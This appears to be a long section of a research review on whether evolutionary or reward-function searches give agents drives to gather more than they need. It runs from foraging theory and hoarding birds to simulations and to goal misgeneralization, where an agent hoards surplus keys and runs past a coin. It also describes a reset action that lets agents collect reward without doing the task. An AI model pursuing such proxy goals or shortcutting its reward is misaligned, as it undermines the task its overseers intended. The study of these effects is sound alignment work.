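Time can impose a limit where appetite does not. The ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, published in 1976, describes an animal that feeds in one patch, such as a bush, and then travels to another. If it has gathered $g(t)$ berries after $t$ minutes in a patch, and travel takes $\tau$ minutes, its average rate of gathering is $g(t)/(t+\tau)$. Setting the derivative of this rate to zero gives the best time to leave, $t^*$:

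$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^* + \tau}$$

The animal should leave when its current rate of gathering has fallen to the average for the whole trip, including travel. Suppose a bush has 30 berries and the animal gathers $g(t) = 30t/(t+4)$ of them in $t$ minutes. If the next bush is $\tau$ minutes away, the best stay is $\sqrt{4\tau}$ minutes. The animal should therefore stay six minutes and take 18 berries when the next bush is nine minutes away, but leave after two minutes with 10 berries when it is one minute away.

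The theorem explains why a good forager leaves food behind, but the animal leaves to gather more elsewhere. To explain why it stops gathering altogether, we have to consider how gathering interferes with its other activities. The same reasoning applies to stored food. *Rank-dependent hoarding effort in willow tits* treats stores as a burden to build up and manage, so the best number of stores is the one with the greatest net benefit. The study tested a model that predicts birds should store more when they can expect worse conditions.

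Some tits and chickadees do not store food. Sherry counts fourteen species that do and two that never or rarely do, with no information on another 31. The great tit is the clearest non-storer. It is larger than other European tits and can push them aside at rich food sources, so it may need stores less. The centre of its range is also farther south, where food may vary less with the seasons. But great tits also live in the far north, so Sherry doubts that the seasons are the whole explanation.

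Under natural selection, an animal that gathers extra food can leave extra young, yet not every tit evolved to hoard. Great tits presumably get hungry like other birds, but they lack the tendency to gather more than they currently need. If that tendency depends so much on circumstances in animals, it is unlikely to arise automatically in a search that never gives a policy more copies for collecting more keys.

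An experiment with black-capped chickadees is relevant to why some species store food. Sherry and Vaccarino removed the birds' hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory for places. Over five days of trials, the birds stored seeds and searched for them as intensely as other chickadees, but found them no more often than chance would predict. They therefore kept storing seeds even though doing so had largely stopped helping them get food. Five days may have been too short for the birds to learn this, and the experiment did not offer them a new way of obtaining seeds, so it cannot show whether they kept storing because of a drive or a habit. Sherry points out that a bird's decision to store food needs no more foresight than a migratory bird's annual journey.

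### A hunger signal in a simulated world

Simulations let researchers repeat evolution with one rule changed, which nobody can do with tits. Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev (2001), in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, compared simulated agents that could sense their own needs with agents that could not. The agents lived on a line of 900 cells where patches of grass appeared at random. Each agent could see its own cell and the two beside it. It could rest, move, jump, eat or mate, and every action used energy. An agent died when its energy ran out. When two neighbours mated, both passed some of their energy to the child.

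A network with 63 inherited weights chose each action. In one population, the network also received two signals, which Burtsev and colleagues call motivations. If $R$ is the agent's energy, the motivations to find food and to mate are

$$M_E = \max\left\{\frac{R_0 - R}{R_0},\, 0\right\}, \qquad M_R = \min\left\{\frac{R}{R_1},\, 1\right\}$$

The designers considered $R_0$ the optimal energy level and set $R_1$, the level best suited to reproduction, to half of $R_0$. An agent with a quarter of $R_0$ has a food motivation of 0.75 and a mating motivation of 0.5. At $R_0$ its food motivation reaches zero, like the hunger of an animal that has eaten enough.

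Agents in both populations started with the same instincts. They ate grass that they could see, tried to mate with any neighbour, and jumped away when they had neighbours on both sides. The weights from the motivation signals started at zero, so the signals at first had no effect. Burtsev and colleagues then ran both populations at three levels of food:

| Chance of new grass per cell at each step | Agents with motivations | Agents without motivations |
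|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | Died out | Died out |
| 1 in 200 | Survived | Died out |
| 1 in 20 | Survived in larger numbers | Survived |

Mating explains most of the difference at the middle level. Producing a child took five times the energy in a portion of grass, and even a failed attempt to mate used as much energy as twenty steps of rest. Agents without motivations tried to mate with any neighbour they saw, however little energy they had left. Agents with motivations evolved to suppress mating when their energy was low and look for food instead. When they had plenty of energy, they mainly tried to mate, though they still ate sometimes.

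In this experiment, an internal signal gained control over behaviour through selection, which is part of what it means to install a drive. But the designers wrote the formula for hunger, including the point at which it disappears, so evolution could change how strongly the network responded to hunger but not when hunger stopped. The results therefore show that a bounded drive can be useful, but not that evolution would have produced the bound. Burtsev and colleagues present example runs without statistics across repeated runs, so it is hard to know how reliably the middle population survives.

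### An evolved reward for food

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) describes a simulation in which any reward for food had to evolve. Each agent inherited its parent's reward function with random changes, started with a random policy, and learned throughout its life to collect more reward.

The agents were discs that moved around a walled area by pushing with the left and right sides of their bodies. An agent's reward at time $t$ was

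$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of food items it ate and $|a_t|$ is the size of its motor output. Evolution could change the two weights, $w_{\text{food}}$ and $w_{\text{act}}$. A positive food weight made eating rewarding, and a negative movement weight worked like fatigue. Both weights started close to zero.

No fitness function compared the agents. Each had an energy level $e$, which rose when it ate and fell with time and movement, and two formulas turned this energy into deaths and births. The hazard, which is the probability of dying in a given step, was the sum of an ageing part, which depended on age $t$, and a hunger part, which depended on energy:

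$$h_{\text{age}} = A\exp(\mu t), \qquad h_{\text{hunger}} = \frac{H}{1 + K\exp(\lambda e)}$$

$A$, $H$, $K$, $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are positive constants. The ageing part rises throughout life regardless of energy. The hunger part falls as the agent gains energy, so hungry agents are more likely to die. The probability of having a child in a given step was

$$b(e) = \frac{\kappa_b}{1 + \exp(-\beta_b\, e)}$$

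Kanagawa and Doya describe a birth rate that rises with energy, which requires a minus sign that the published equation lacks. A parent gave 40 per cent of its energy to each child.

Under the birth formula, each extra unit of energy adds less to an agent's chance of having a child. With the published settings, an agent with no energy has a child with probability 0.0002 per step. At 20 units of energy, the amount the first agents started with, the probability is about 0.00035, and it cannot exceed 0.0004. A very large store could still benefit an agent's children, since they start with a share of it.

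After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the food weight was positive for nearly all agents in all five runs, and mostly above 4. Without selection, random changes would have spread the weights in both directions. Selection had therefore produced a reward for eating that no programmer had specified. The sign of the weight is more informative than its size, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number would not change which policy is best.

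The movement weight evolved to be slightly negative in three runs, as one would expect if agents benefit from saving energy. In the other two it became strongly positive, although moving used energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps newborn agents explore before they have found any food, but may hinder adults that already know how to forage.

A reward for movement can easily outweigh the reward for food. The energy figures imply a typical motor output of at least 50. At that output, a movement weight of 1 gives an agent 0.5 reward per step, so eight steps give as much reward as one food item with a weight of 4. Agents in the two runs with strongly positive movement weights may have fed themselves largely by moving a lot. Selection favoured movement reward as a proxy because movement correlated with finding food.

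Kanagawa and Doya then made food easier to find by shrinking the area while keeping the supply the same, which raised consumption from 0.001 to 0.0045 items per step. In this easy world, the food weight became slightly positive but rarely large, and the movement weight showed no clear tendency. Almost nothing evolved when food always appeared around the centre. Agents with a weak reward for food could probably still find enough in these easy worlds to survive and reproduce, so a stronger reward gave little advantage. When the food moved periodically from corner to corner, large food rewards evolved again, and the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs.

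Selection also only weakly constrained some rewards. When Kanagawa and Doya added a poisonous food that drained energy, most runs evolved a positive reward for eating it, even though the agents could tell it apart from normal food. The reward for normal food was larger, and that was apparently enough for the population to survive. For a poor food that gave a little energy, the evolved reward weights ranged from negative to positive. An evolutionary search can leave agents with a positive reward for something that harms them, provided the harm is small compared with what they gain elsewhere.

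None of these agents could evolve satiety, because the reward function had no term for energy and an item of food earned the same reward whether the agent was starving or full. Kanagawa and Doya therefore built in an unbounded reward, as Burtsev and colleagues had built in a bounded one. Testing which kind evolution favors would require letting the reward for food vary with the agent's energy and seeing whether that reward evolved to fall as energy rose.

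### Restraint in shared ecosystems

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes a simulation in which food grew mainly beside other food and only rarely elsewhere, so an agent that cleared a patch also destroyed most of its future harvest. The agents had no reward function. Each inherited the weights of a small neural network with memory, and produced a mutated copy of itself whenever it had kept its energy above a threshold for long enough.

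At first the population ate almost all the food around it. Food became scarce across most of the map, which came close to a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals exhaust a resource that they would all do better to preserve. Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations. In the run that Hamon and colleagues studied most closely, two foraging strategies then coexisted. Some agents travelled in nearly straight lines and ate what they came across, while others stayed near a patch of food and waited for it to spread.

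Hamon and colleagues took 50 agents from the end of this run and tested them alone in small worlds with different amounts of food. They divided each test into periods of 20 steps and measured greediness as

$$G = \frac{\text{periods in which the agent ate}}{\text{periods in which it could see food}}$$

Only nine of the 50 agents were significantly less greedy when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. At a 5 per cent significance threshold, chance alone might produce two or three such results, so some of the restraint is probably real.

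This restraint might come from satiety or from a strategy of leaving food to grow. Energy could not rise above 3 units, so a full agent gained nothing by eating. But the network did not receive the agent's energy level as an input, only what the agent could see, its last action and whether it had just eaten, so any sense of fullness would have had to come from memory. Hamon and colleagues favour the second explanation because the agents stayed close to food they were not eating. They suggest that kin selection may have helped, because offspring appeared beside their parents and would inherit the patch.

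When Hamon and colleagues allowed reproduction during the tests, the arrival of new agents significantly raised average consumption. The group later slowed down again, and its members spread out and waited near food without eating it. In another full run, the agents had destroyed nearly all the patches, and hardly any agents stayed in one place. The agents apparently hold back only when there is still food to preserve.

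Much larger simulations have produced more aggressive gathering. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, evolved populations of more than 60,000 agents that needed water, energy and a material called biomass. Agents that strayed too far from water died and left their biomass on land. Given a compass, some lineages evolved to walk inland, collect this biomass and return to the water. In one run they cleared a whole beach in about 50,000 steps. In a comparable population without a compass, agents kept dying on land until nearly all the biomass was there, and the population died out.

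The agents could also attack one another and eat what the dead had been carrying. Agents with vision attacked relatively rarely but killed in about three-quarters of their attacks, which Bejjani and colleagues interpret as a sign of specialised predation. Each agent's network had no memory and simply mapped what the agent sensed at that moment, including its own stores of water and food, to the next action. Acquisitive behaviour such as long expeditions and predation therefore does not require a plan, and we cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the agents valued what they collected.

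### What energy does in these simulations

The free-copying objection applies to all these simulations, because their rules make reproduction depend on energy or other resources:

| Simulation | How reproduction depends on resources | Built-in limit on gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Burtsev and colleagues | Parents give energy to the child | Hunger falls to zero at a set energy level |
| Kanagawa and Doya | Births become likelier with more energy, and the parent gives away 40 per cent | None in the reward function |
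| Hamon and colleagues | Parents must keep their energy above a threshold | Energy cannot exceed 3 units |
| Bejjani and colleagues | Parents must gather enough to supply the child | The stomach has a fixed capacity |

Hamon and colleagues come closest to letting agents copy themselves without giving up resources, since they don't mention any loss to the parent. But their copying rule still depends on how much energy an agent holds, so the search is still acquisitive. The same is true of searches over language-model agents that must stay within an energy budget to survive.

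Kanagawa and Doya's food weights are good evidence that selection can give agents an inherited reward for acquiring something. The evidence from these simulations is limited, though, because in theirs, as in Polyworld, the outer process already favoured agents that acquired more. In terms of the Price equation, the rules of the simulated world guaranteed a positive covariance between gathering food and leaving copies, at least while food was scarce. In a non-acquisitive search, that covariance has to come from the task.

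In Kanagawa and Doya's small world, food still supplied energy and energy raised the birth rate, but food was so easy to find that a stronger liking for it seems to have brought few extra offspring, and the food weight stayed small. A maze search would probably have a similar result if every agent could easily find enough keys.

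## Experiments that search for reward functions

Some researchers, unlike Kanagawa and Doya, have searched for reward functions without making reproduction depend on energy. Their programs score each function by how well agents that learn from it do at a task, and agents don't have to use up any resources to be copied. If such a search favours a reward for something the score doesn't measure, that reward probably helps agents succeed at the task.

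### A penalty for thirst

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, placed an agent in a grid of 36 squares divided by walls into four rooms. Food was always in one corner and water in another, but the corners differed from one agent's world to the next. Eating raised the agent's fitness by one and stopped its hunger for one step. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

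Food corresponds to the doors in the maze example, and water corresponds to the keys. The score counts only food, but the agent needs water to get food.

Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a value between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. Agents learned from these rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Some of the functions were "fitness-based", meaning that they distinguished only between being hungry and having just eaten. The best function also took thirst into account:

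| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Has just eaten, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Has just eaten, not thirsty | 0.5 |

Agents were hungry almost all the time, so the first two rows matter most. They amount to a penalty of 0.04 per step for being thirsty. Every reward function that did better than the best fitness-based one had a penalty of this kind.

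The search also limited the size of the penalty. Average fitness was highest with a penalty of 0.04 and lower with larger or smaller ones. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer than the best one did, but those agents were rewarded so much for not being thirsty that they ate too seldom. Staying near the water kept agents away from the food, so the search favored only a small liking for water.

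An agent with the best reward function should still learn to drink in a world that has water but no food, because thirst would lower its reward by 0.04 per step. Singh and colleagues did not run that test, but the prediction follows from the values in the table. The thirst penalty is a weak drive by the definition used for the maze agents, since it would make an agent drink where drinking brings no benefit. The experiment could not show whether a search would favour stockpiling, because the agent could not store water and drinking did nothing for an agent that was not thirsty.

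Singh and colleagues tested every function on a fixed list. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming to evolve small computer programs that each calculated a reward. The evolved programs did better than the best function on the list when given only the agent's hunger and thirst, because the search was not restricted to preset values. They did slightly better still when they could also use the agent's position.

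Niekum then added two or four irrelevant inputs, which were random whole numbers from 0 to 4. Evolution took little longer to find good rewards. These early results come from one small world, but they suggest that a search can filter out things unrelated to the score. Surplus keys would be harder to filter out than random numbers, because they look exactly like useful keys.

### A reward for opening empty boxes

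In another experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat immediately. An open box had a one in ten chance of closing at each step. The score again counted only meals. The search covered 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and on whether each box was closed, half-open or open.

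In one version of the experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. Under the best reward function for this version, a hungry agent lost 0.05 per step in most situations but only 0.01 while a box was half-open. Agents therefore learned where the boxes were and how to open them before the boxes held food, so they could start eating as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn at that point that opening boxes led to food.

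This resembles the earlier test in which an agent lives in a maze with keys but no doors. The agents never ate from a box during the first half of their lives, so their liking for opening boxes must have come from the reward function, not from learning that boxes led to food. But the search scored whole lifetimes, and opening empty boxes was useful practice for the second half. The experiment did not show what the agents would do in a world where the boxes never held food.

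The best function also rewarded opening boxes when they held food from the start, so practice was not the only reason to reward it. A hungry agent received 0.1 or 0.2 while a box was half-open. An agent that had just eaten received 0.3 or 0.7, depending on whether one box or both were open.

Singh and colleagues report that agents with the best reward ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, while those with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Running was more efficient because an open box took ten steps on average to close, and the walk to the other box was shorter. As with thirst, a search could overshoot, since some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time without stopping to eat.

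### Why a search rewards the means

A fitness-based reward is one of the candidates in each of these searches, so the best function found cannot have lower average fitness than the fitness-based one. It can do better only by making up for something the agent lacks. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple fitness-based reward would suffice if agents lived long enough in a stable world and had a learning algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy. In the box experiment, the agents' lives were too short for such a reward to suffice.

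A third experiment used agents that could not see their food. An agent had to find a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and after it ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two. The agent built a model of its world and planned with it, but the model assumed that what the agent observed at the moment was all it needed to know. As a result it predicted food in places where the agent had found food before. The search combined a reward for eating with a reward for doing something the agent had not done recently:

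$$r = \beta_F\, s + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The best weights were $\beta_F = 0.147$ and $\beta_c = 0.989$. An agent that repeated an action after ten steps received 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, from the $c$ term, six times the reward for eating. Over 10,000 steps, agents with these weights ate 409 worms on average. Agents that moved at random ate about 61, and those rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one.

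The search gave exploration far more weight than the only thing that counted toward the score. Evolved rewards can therefore differ greatly from the score, and the size of the reward for an activity is a poor measure of how much that activity directly contributes to fitness.

These results fit Hubinger and colleagues' argument that a proxy can reduce the reasoning an agent has to do. Similarly, a reward for keys would help most when agents have too little time or ability to learn what keys are for. Searches that use more capable learners might therefore produce weaker preferences for means such as keys.

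Learning does not necessarily remove such a liking, though. Engineers often speed up learning with "shaping" rewards, which do not change which policy is best and lose their influence as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues' reward functions, however, can change which policy is best. The agents looking for worms needed to keep exploring throughout their lives, which a shaping reward could not have made them do.

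Agents also need other rewards when the score arrives too rarely. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena, using only the pixels on the screen and the game points. An agent learns little from a result that comes at the end of a long game, so each agent also had its own internal reward. The agents learned to maximise this reward, while an outer search adjusted it by replacing weak agents with altered copies of better ones. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives capturing a flag as an example of the internal goals. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

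This experiment shows that researchers can search for rewards in a complex game, but it provides little evidence about surplus gathering. A team wins by capturing flags, so valuing flags is close to valuing the score, and a player cannot stockpile them. The survey also reports that the agents were more collaborative than human participants, so giving each agent its own reward did not prevent teamwork.

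### Metoyer's four needs

The search closest to the maze example is by Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*. It used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and other objects. Agents received the task's own reward plus an internal reward based on four needs. Seeing a new view, picking up any object, dropping an object, and opening or closing a door each relieved one need. (Opening a box counted as a door event.)

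Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. At every step it grows by a refill rate $g_k$, and if the matching event occurs it falls by an amount $s_k$, the relief. With $w_k$ for the weight of each need, the agent's total drive and its internal reward are

$$V(h) = \sum_k w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})$$

Suppose picking up an object has a weight of 0.632 and lowers the need from 0.5 to 0. The first pickup earns the agent 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. If the need never refills, the second pickup earns nothing. With a negative weight, the agent would lose reward by picking something up.

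The search could vary twelve numbers: the weight, relief and refill rate of each need. It scored each set by how quickly and reliably agents learned two tasks, DoorKey-8x8 and UnlockPickup, which both require an agent to pick up a key and use it on a door. For each training run, Metoyer recorded the agent's recent success rate at 98 points and took the average. A set's fitness was this average over both tasks. The search was non-acquisitive because the score did not count pickups or objects held, and copying did not require agents to give anything up.

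Metoyer compared two ways of choosing candidates. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, drew ten at a time and shifted its later draws toward the better ones. Random search drew its candidates without using earlier results. Each method tried 120 candidates, and each candidate got three training runs on each of the two tasks, for 1,440 runs. Metoyer then retested the three best candidates from each method with ten new runs per candidate on each task, which added 120 runs and brought the total to 1,560. The best retested candidate from CMA-ES became reward E, and the best from random search became reward R.

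Retesting mattered because three runs per task gave noisy scores. E fell from 0.692 to 0.596, while R rose from 0.610 to 0.632. All three CMA-ES finalists originally ranked above all three from random search, but retesting reversed that order.

### What the search rewarded

Candidates with a positive weight on pickups had an average fitness of 0.320, against 0.106 for those with a negative weight. CMA-ES favoured candidates that resembled its earlier successes, so some other feature they shared could explain the difference. Among candidates from random search, which set each number independently at random, the averages were 0.183 and 0.071. Metoyer chose these comparisons after seeing the search results and ran no significance tests on them. They are suggestive evidence that selecting for task success can favour rewards for picking things up.

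A pickup need that refills renews the agent's interest in picking things up throughout an episode, and the search appears to have favoured needs that did not refill. Candidates whose pickup need never refilled had an average fitness of 0.338, against 0.156 for the others. In random search the averages were 0.176 and 0.107. Candidates whose door need never refilled also had higher average fitness. Both training tasks follow one short sequence of a key and a door, so a single reward for each step is enough to guide a learner, and further pickups may only distract it.

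The two selected rewards fit this pattern, although they place very different values on pickups. The amounts below follow from their weights and reliefs:

| Event | First event under E | Need refills under E | First event under R | Need refills under R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | Yes | 0.09 | Yes |
| Pickup | 0.16 | No | 0.01 | No |
| Drop | 0.24 | No | A loss of at most 0.003 | Yes |
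| Door or box | 0.10 | No | 0.10 | No |

An agent with reward E earns something for its first pickup in each episode and more for then dropping the object. Later pickups earn nothing, so E gives the agent little incentive to hoard. But E's high weight on drops may not mean much, because in random search the candidates with a positive weight on drops did worse on average than those with a negative weight.

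Reward R's weight on pickups is only 0.039, so an agent earns about a sixteenth as much for its first pickup as it does under E. R still did about as well as E on the tasks used in the search. A large reward for pickups was therefore unnecessary, though reward functions with a positive weight on pickups tended to score better.

Metoyer also tested both rewards on a new task, KeyCorridorS3R2, in which the agent has to open a side room to find the key before it can unlock another door. For comparison, some agents learned from the task's own reward alone, some received a bonus for new views, and others used a satiation reward that Metoyer had designed by hand. The table gives each group's average success rate during training, over 20 new runs per task:

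| Internal reward | DoorKey-8x8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 (new task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for new views | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| E | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| R | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Satiation reward | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Metoyer published the main tests and their predictions before running the search. As predicted, E did better on the new task than R, than the bonus for new views, and than no internal reward. Metoyer also predicted that E would beat R on the two original tasks, but neither test showed this. We cannot tell whether pickups caused E's advantage over R on the new task, because the two rewards also differ in every other need.

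Only four of the 20 agents with E learned to solve the new task reliably, while all 20 with the satiation reward did. For this task, Metoyer had set the satiation reward to count only key pickups and the opening of the locked door, and its needs refilled. E counts any door, and its door need doesn't refill. Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that an agent might use up that need on the door to the side room and then have no further reason to approach the locked one. If so, a search that included tasks with several doors might select a need that refills, which would keep agents returning to doors. The limits on an evolved drive would then depend on how many times the tasks require the behaviour.

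### The limit that Metoyer built in

The search could not have found an unlimited liking for objects, whatever the tasks. Without discounting, the rewards from all $T$ steps of an episode add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1})\big] = V(h_0) - V(h_T)$$

The terms in between cancel, so the total depends only on the needs at the start and the end. For E, the total cannot exceed 0.64, no matter how many objects the agent picks up. Metoyer proves that this limit also holds when the agent discounts later rewards.

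A refill rate above zero does not remove the limit, because the agent loses reward while a need grows. For example, if a pickup need has a weight of 1, a refill rate of 1/20 and full relief, a pickup brings it to zero. Over the next ten steps, the need climbs back to 0.5 and the agent loses 0.25, which another pickup restores. Such an agent would have a recurring appetite, like hunger, but it could not earn more and more reward by accumulating things. MiniGrid agents can also carry only one object at a time.

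Metoyer therefore decided that there would be a limit. The search did select between a pickup need that stays satisfied for the rest of the episode and one that keeps returning. E and R both have the first kind, although R's need takes two pickups to satisfy. This is good evidence for a small drive that fits the task, but it does not show whether selection would limit a drive that the reward function allowed to grow.

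Such a drive was easy to find. Metoyer suggests that four conditions may matter most: a positive weight on pickups, a positive weight on doors, no refill for pickups, and no refill for doors. Random search had a one in two chance of meeting each condition, so about one candidate in sixteen would meet all four. This would explain why random search did about as well as CMA-ES. Reward R meets all four conditions, though its weight on pickups is barely positive.

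### The reset action

In a final test, Metoyer gave agents with reward E an action that was absent during the search and set all their needs to zero. An agent that used it at the start of an episode collected the full 0.64 without touching a key or a door. On DoorKey-8x8, the average success rate during training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 for agents with no internal reward. The number of agents that learned to solve the task reliably fell from 20 out of 20 to four.

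The reset gave agents the reward they would otherwise have earned by handling keys and doors, so the reward no longer guided them through the task. This explains why E stopped helping but not why it did harm. Near the end of training, the agents used the reset on 7.9 per cent of steps, below the 14.3 per cent expected from choosing among the seven actions at random, so they were not using it compulsively. Their choices overall remained close to random, while agents without the reset had settled on a consistent way to solve the task.

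The reward depended on the agent's needs and not on the objects themselves, so an agent could satisfy it without acquiring anything. But no agent had a reset during the search, so the search could not reject a reward for how it would work with one. Similarly, the search could not reject a reward for making agents gather a surplus if the training worlds never contained more objects than an agent could use.

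### Rewards written by a language model

Metoyer's search could only adjust numbers in a fixed formula. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, let language models write whole reward functions as short programs, and did not set a task to score them by. Each candidate in their system, also called Habitats, consists of a reward function and a policy trained on it. The system tests every policy under every reward function in the population. If $F_{ij}$ is the total reward that policy $i$ collects under reward function $j$, candidate $i$ survives when

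$$F_{ii} = \max_k F_{ki} \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{ii} > F_{\text{random},\,i}$$

The rule keeps a candidate only if no other policy does better at the candidate's own reward and the candidate's policy beats random behaviour. Like MAP-Elites, it can keep many specialists at once. In one run, a policy trained on a reward called *The Composite Arithmetic Solver* outdid four specialists at their own rewards and displaced them all.

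One language model, the Planner, then reviews the survivors and the population's diversity, chooses parents, and proposes changes. Another, the Mutator, turns each proposal into code. The selection step is non-acquisitive because the survivor rule contains no term for resources and copying requires none.

Only one of the four environments, a card game without a goal, had anything to gather. The game had 32 cards numbered from 1 to 8. An agent could hold one card in its hand and place three on the table. It could draw, play, take back or discard a card, or pass. The other environments were a cart with a pole and two simulated bodies, a hopper and a cheetah.

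The card rewards that Bolouri and colleagues describe are for specific arrangements of cards. *The Sorting Table* required three cards in ascending order, *The Perfect Triplet* three of the same value, and *The Summation Table* two cards that added up to the third. Later rewards combined such conditions, such as a sandwich pattern made of prime numbers. An agent has to gather three cards to make a triplet, but none of the stated goals gives more reward for holding more cards. The paper does include a reward for the total value of cards played, as one of ten test tasks that Bolouri and colleagues fixed before evolution began.

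This is only weak evidence that rewards for hoarding did not evolve. The examples are a selection, and the programs may also contain smaller rewards for progress toward the goal, such as placing a card. There was also room for only four cards, so an agent could not have accumulated many.

If a hoarding reward had appeared, it might have come from the prompts rather than from selection. Both language models received a description of the card game that listed "hoarding cards" as an example of a possible objective, alongside patterns, matching values and cycling cards. The Mutator was also told to write simple rewards that would lead to interesting and varied behaviour, and not to repeat earlier functions. These instructions could introduce a hoarding reward, or discourage further versions of one, regardless of the survivor rule.

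The rule seems to neither favor nor penalize hoarding. A policy trained only to fill the table would probably do so faster than one that waited for the right cards, so it would score highest on its own reward and survive. For the same reason, a policy trained only to discard cards could survive. Whether either reward enters the population depends on what the language model writes.

Bolouri and colleagues also measured what the language models contribute by comparing Habitats with two other versions. In one, there was no Planner and the Mutator altered surviving rewards. In the other, the Mutator wrote each new reward without seeing any parents. All three used the same survivor rule. The diversity score measures how differently the policies perform across the population's rewards. In the card game, the final score was 0.67 for Habitats and about 0.39 and 0.38 for the other two. Averaged over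 the four environments, the scores were 0.38, 0.22 and 0.16.

Changing the language model that proposed the rewards also had a large effect. In the card game, again under the same rule, final diversity was 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon. Each figure averages only three runs, and the scores are not on exactly the same scale because each population has its own set of rewards.

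None of these comparisons removed the survivor rule, so they cannot measure the effect of selection. To measure it, an experimenter could keep the same language models but choose survivors at random, then count how often rewards for holding more cards appeared under each rule. The prompt would have to avoid mentioning hoarding, and the game would need room for more than four cards.

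## Experiments on policies trained for a task

Most reinforcement learning agents learn from a reward that engineers choose for the task, rather than a specially evolved one. If such an agent gathers more than it needs, it does so even though no one rewarded it for gathering.

### Keys and chests

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment of this kind, which also appears in the paper's later version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers adapted a game from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with computer-generated levels. The agent moved through a maze containing keys and chests. When it touched a key, the key went into its inventory. It could then touch a chest to open it, which used up the key. The agent earned reward only for opening chests.

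The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Koch and colleagues reversed this ratio in the test mazes and left the rules and the reward unchanged. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. In a maze with ten keys and five chests, that would leave it with five keys it could never use. This describes the agent's typical behavior, as the paper doesn't report an average number of surplus keys.

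During training, chests always outnumbered keys, so every key could open a chest. Collecting every key therefore did not reduce the agent's reward.

Koch and colleagues conclude that the agent learned a simple behavioural objective, which was to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. Like Hubinger and colleagues, they use "behavioural objective" for a goal that fits an agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent represents it internally. They suggest the agent may have learned this objective because keys turn up more often than rewards do. In the later version of the paper, they add that the work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The experiment therefore establishes that task reward alone can produce surplus gathering, but not what causes it.

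### A goal, a habit or a mistake

An agent that wanted keys only to open chests, and knew it had enough, would have stopped collecting them. The agent in the experiment may have valued keys, had a habit of approaching them, or wanted only chests without noticing that the extra keys were useless.

The agent had this information, because it chose its moves from an image of the game that also showed the keys it held. But it had never needed to compare the number of keys with the number of chests, so its network may not have learned to do so.

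The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it had already collected, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen. This looks like a habit triggered by the sight of a key. However, an agent that valued keys and mistook the display for more of them would have done the same.

The agent's persistence doesn't settle what it valued either. The network had no memory and received only the current image, so whatever the agent valued, it could not learn within an episode that its earlier attempts had failed. A rat can learn from failure, so a rat that kept reaching for food it never obtained would be showing a strong habit.

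A separate experiment in the later version shows how hard it is to infer a policy's motives from values stored in its network. In CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which in training always lies at the far right. When Koch and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Its network had two outputs: an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was highest near the end wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. Koch and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent guided by the critic's estimate should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but in all 114 cases the agent kept moving right through the wall.

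In CoinRun, the actor and the critic learned different things. So even if the critic in the keys-and-chests agent assigned a high value to holding keys, that would not show that the actor gathered keys for that reason.

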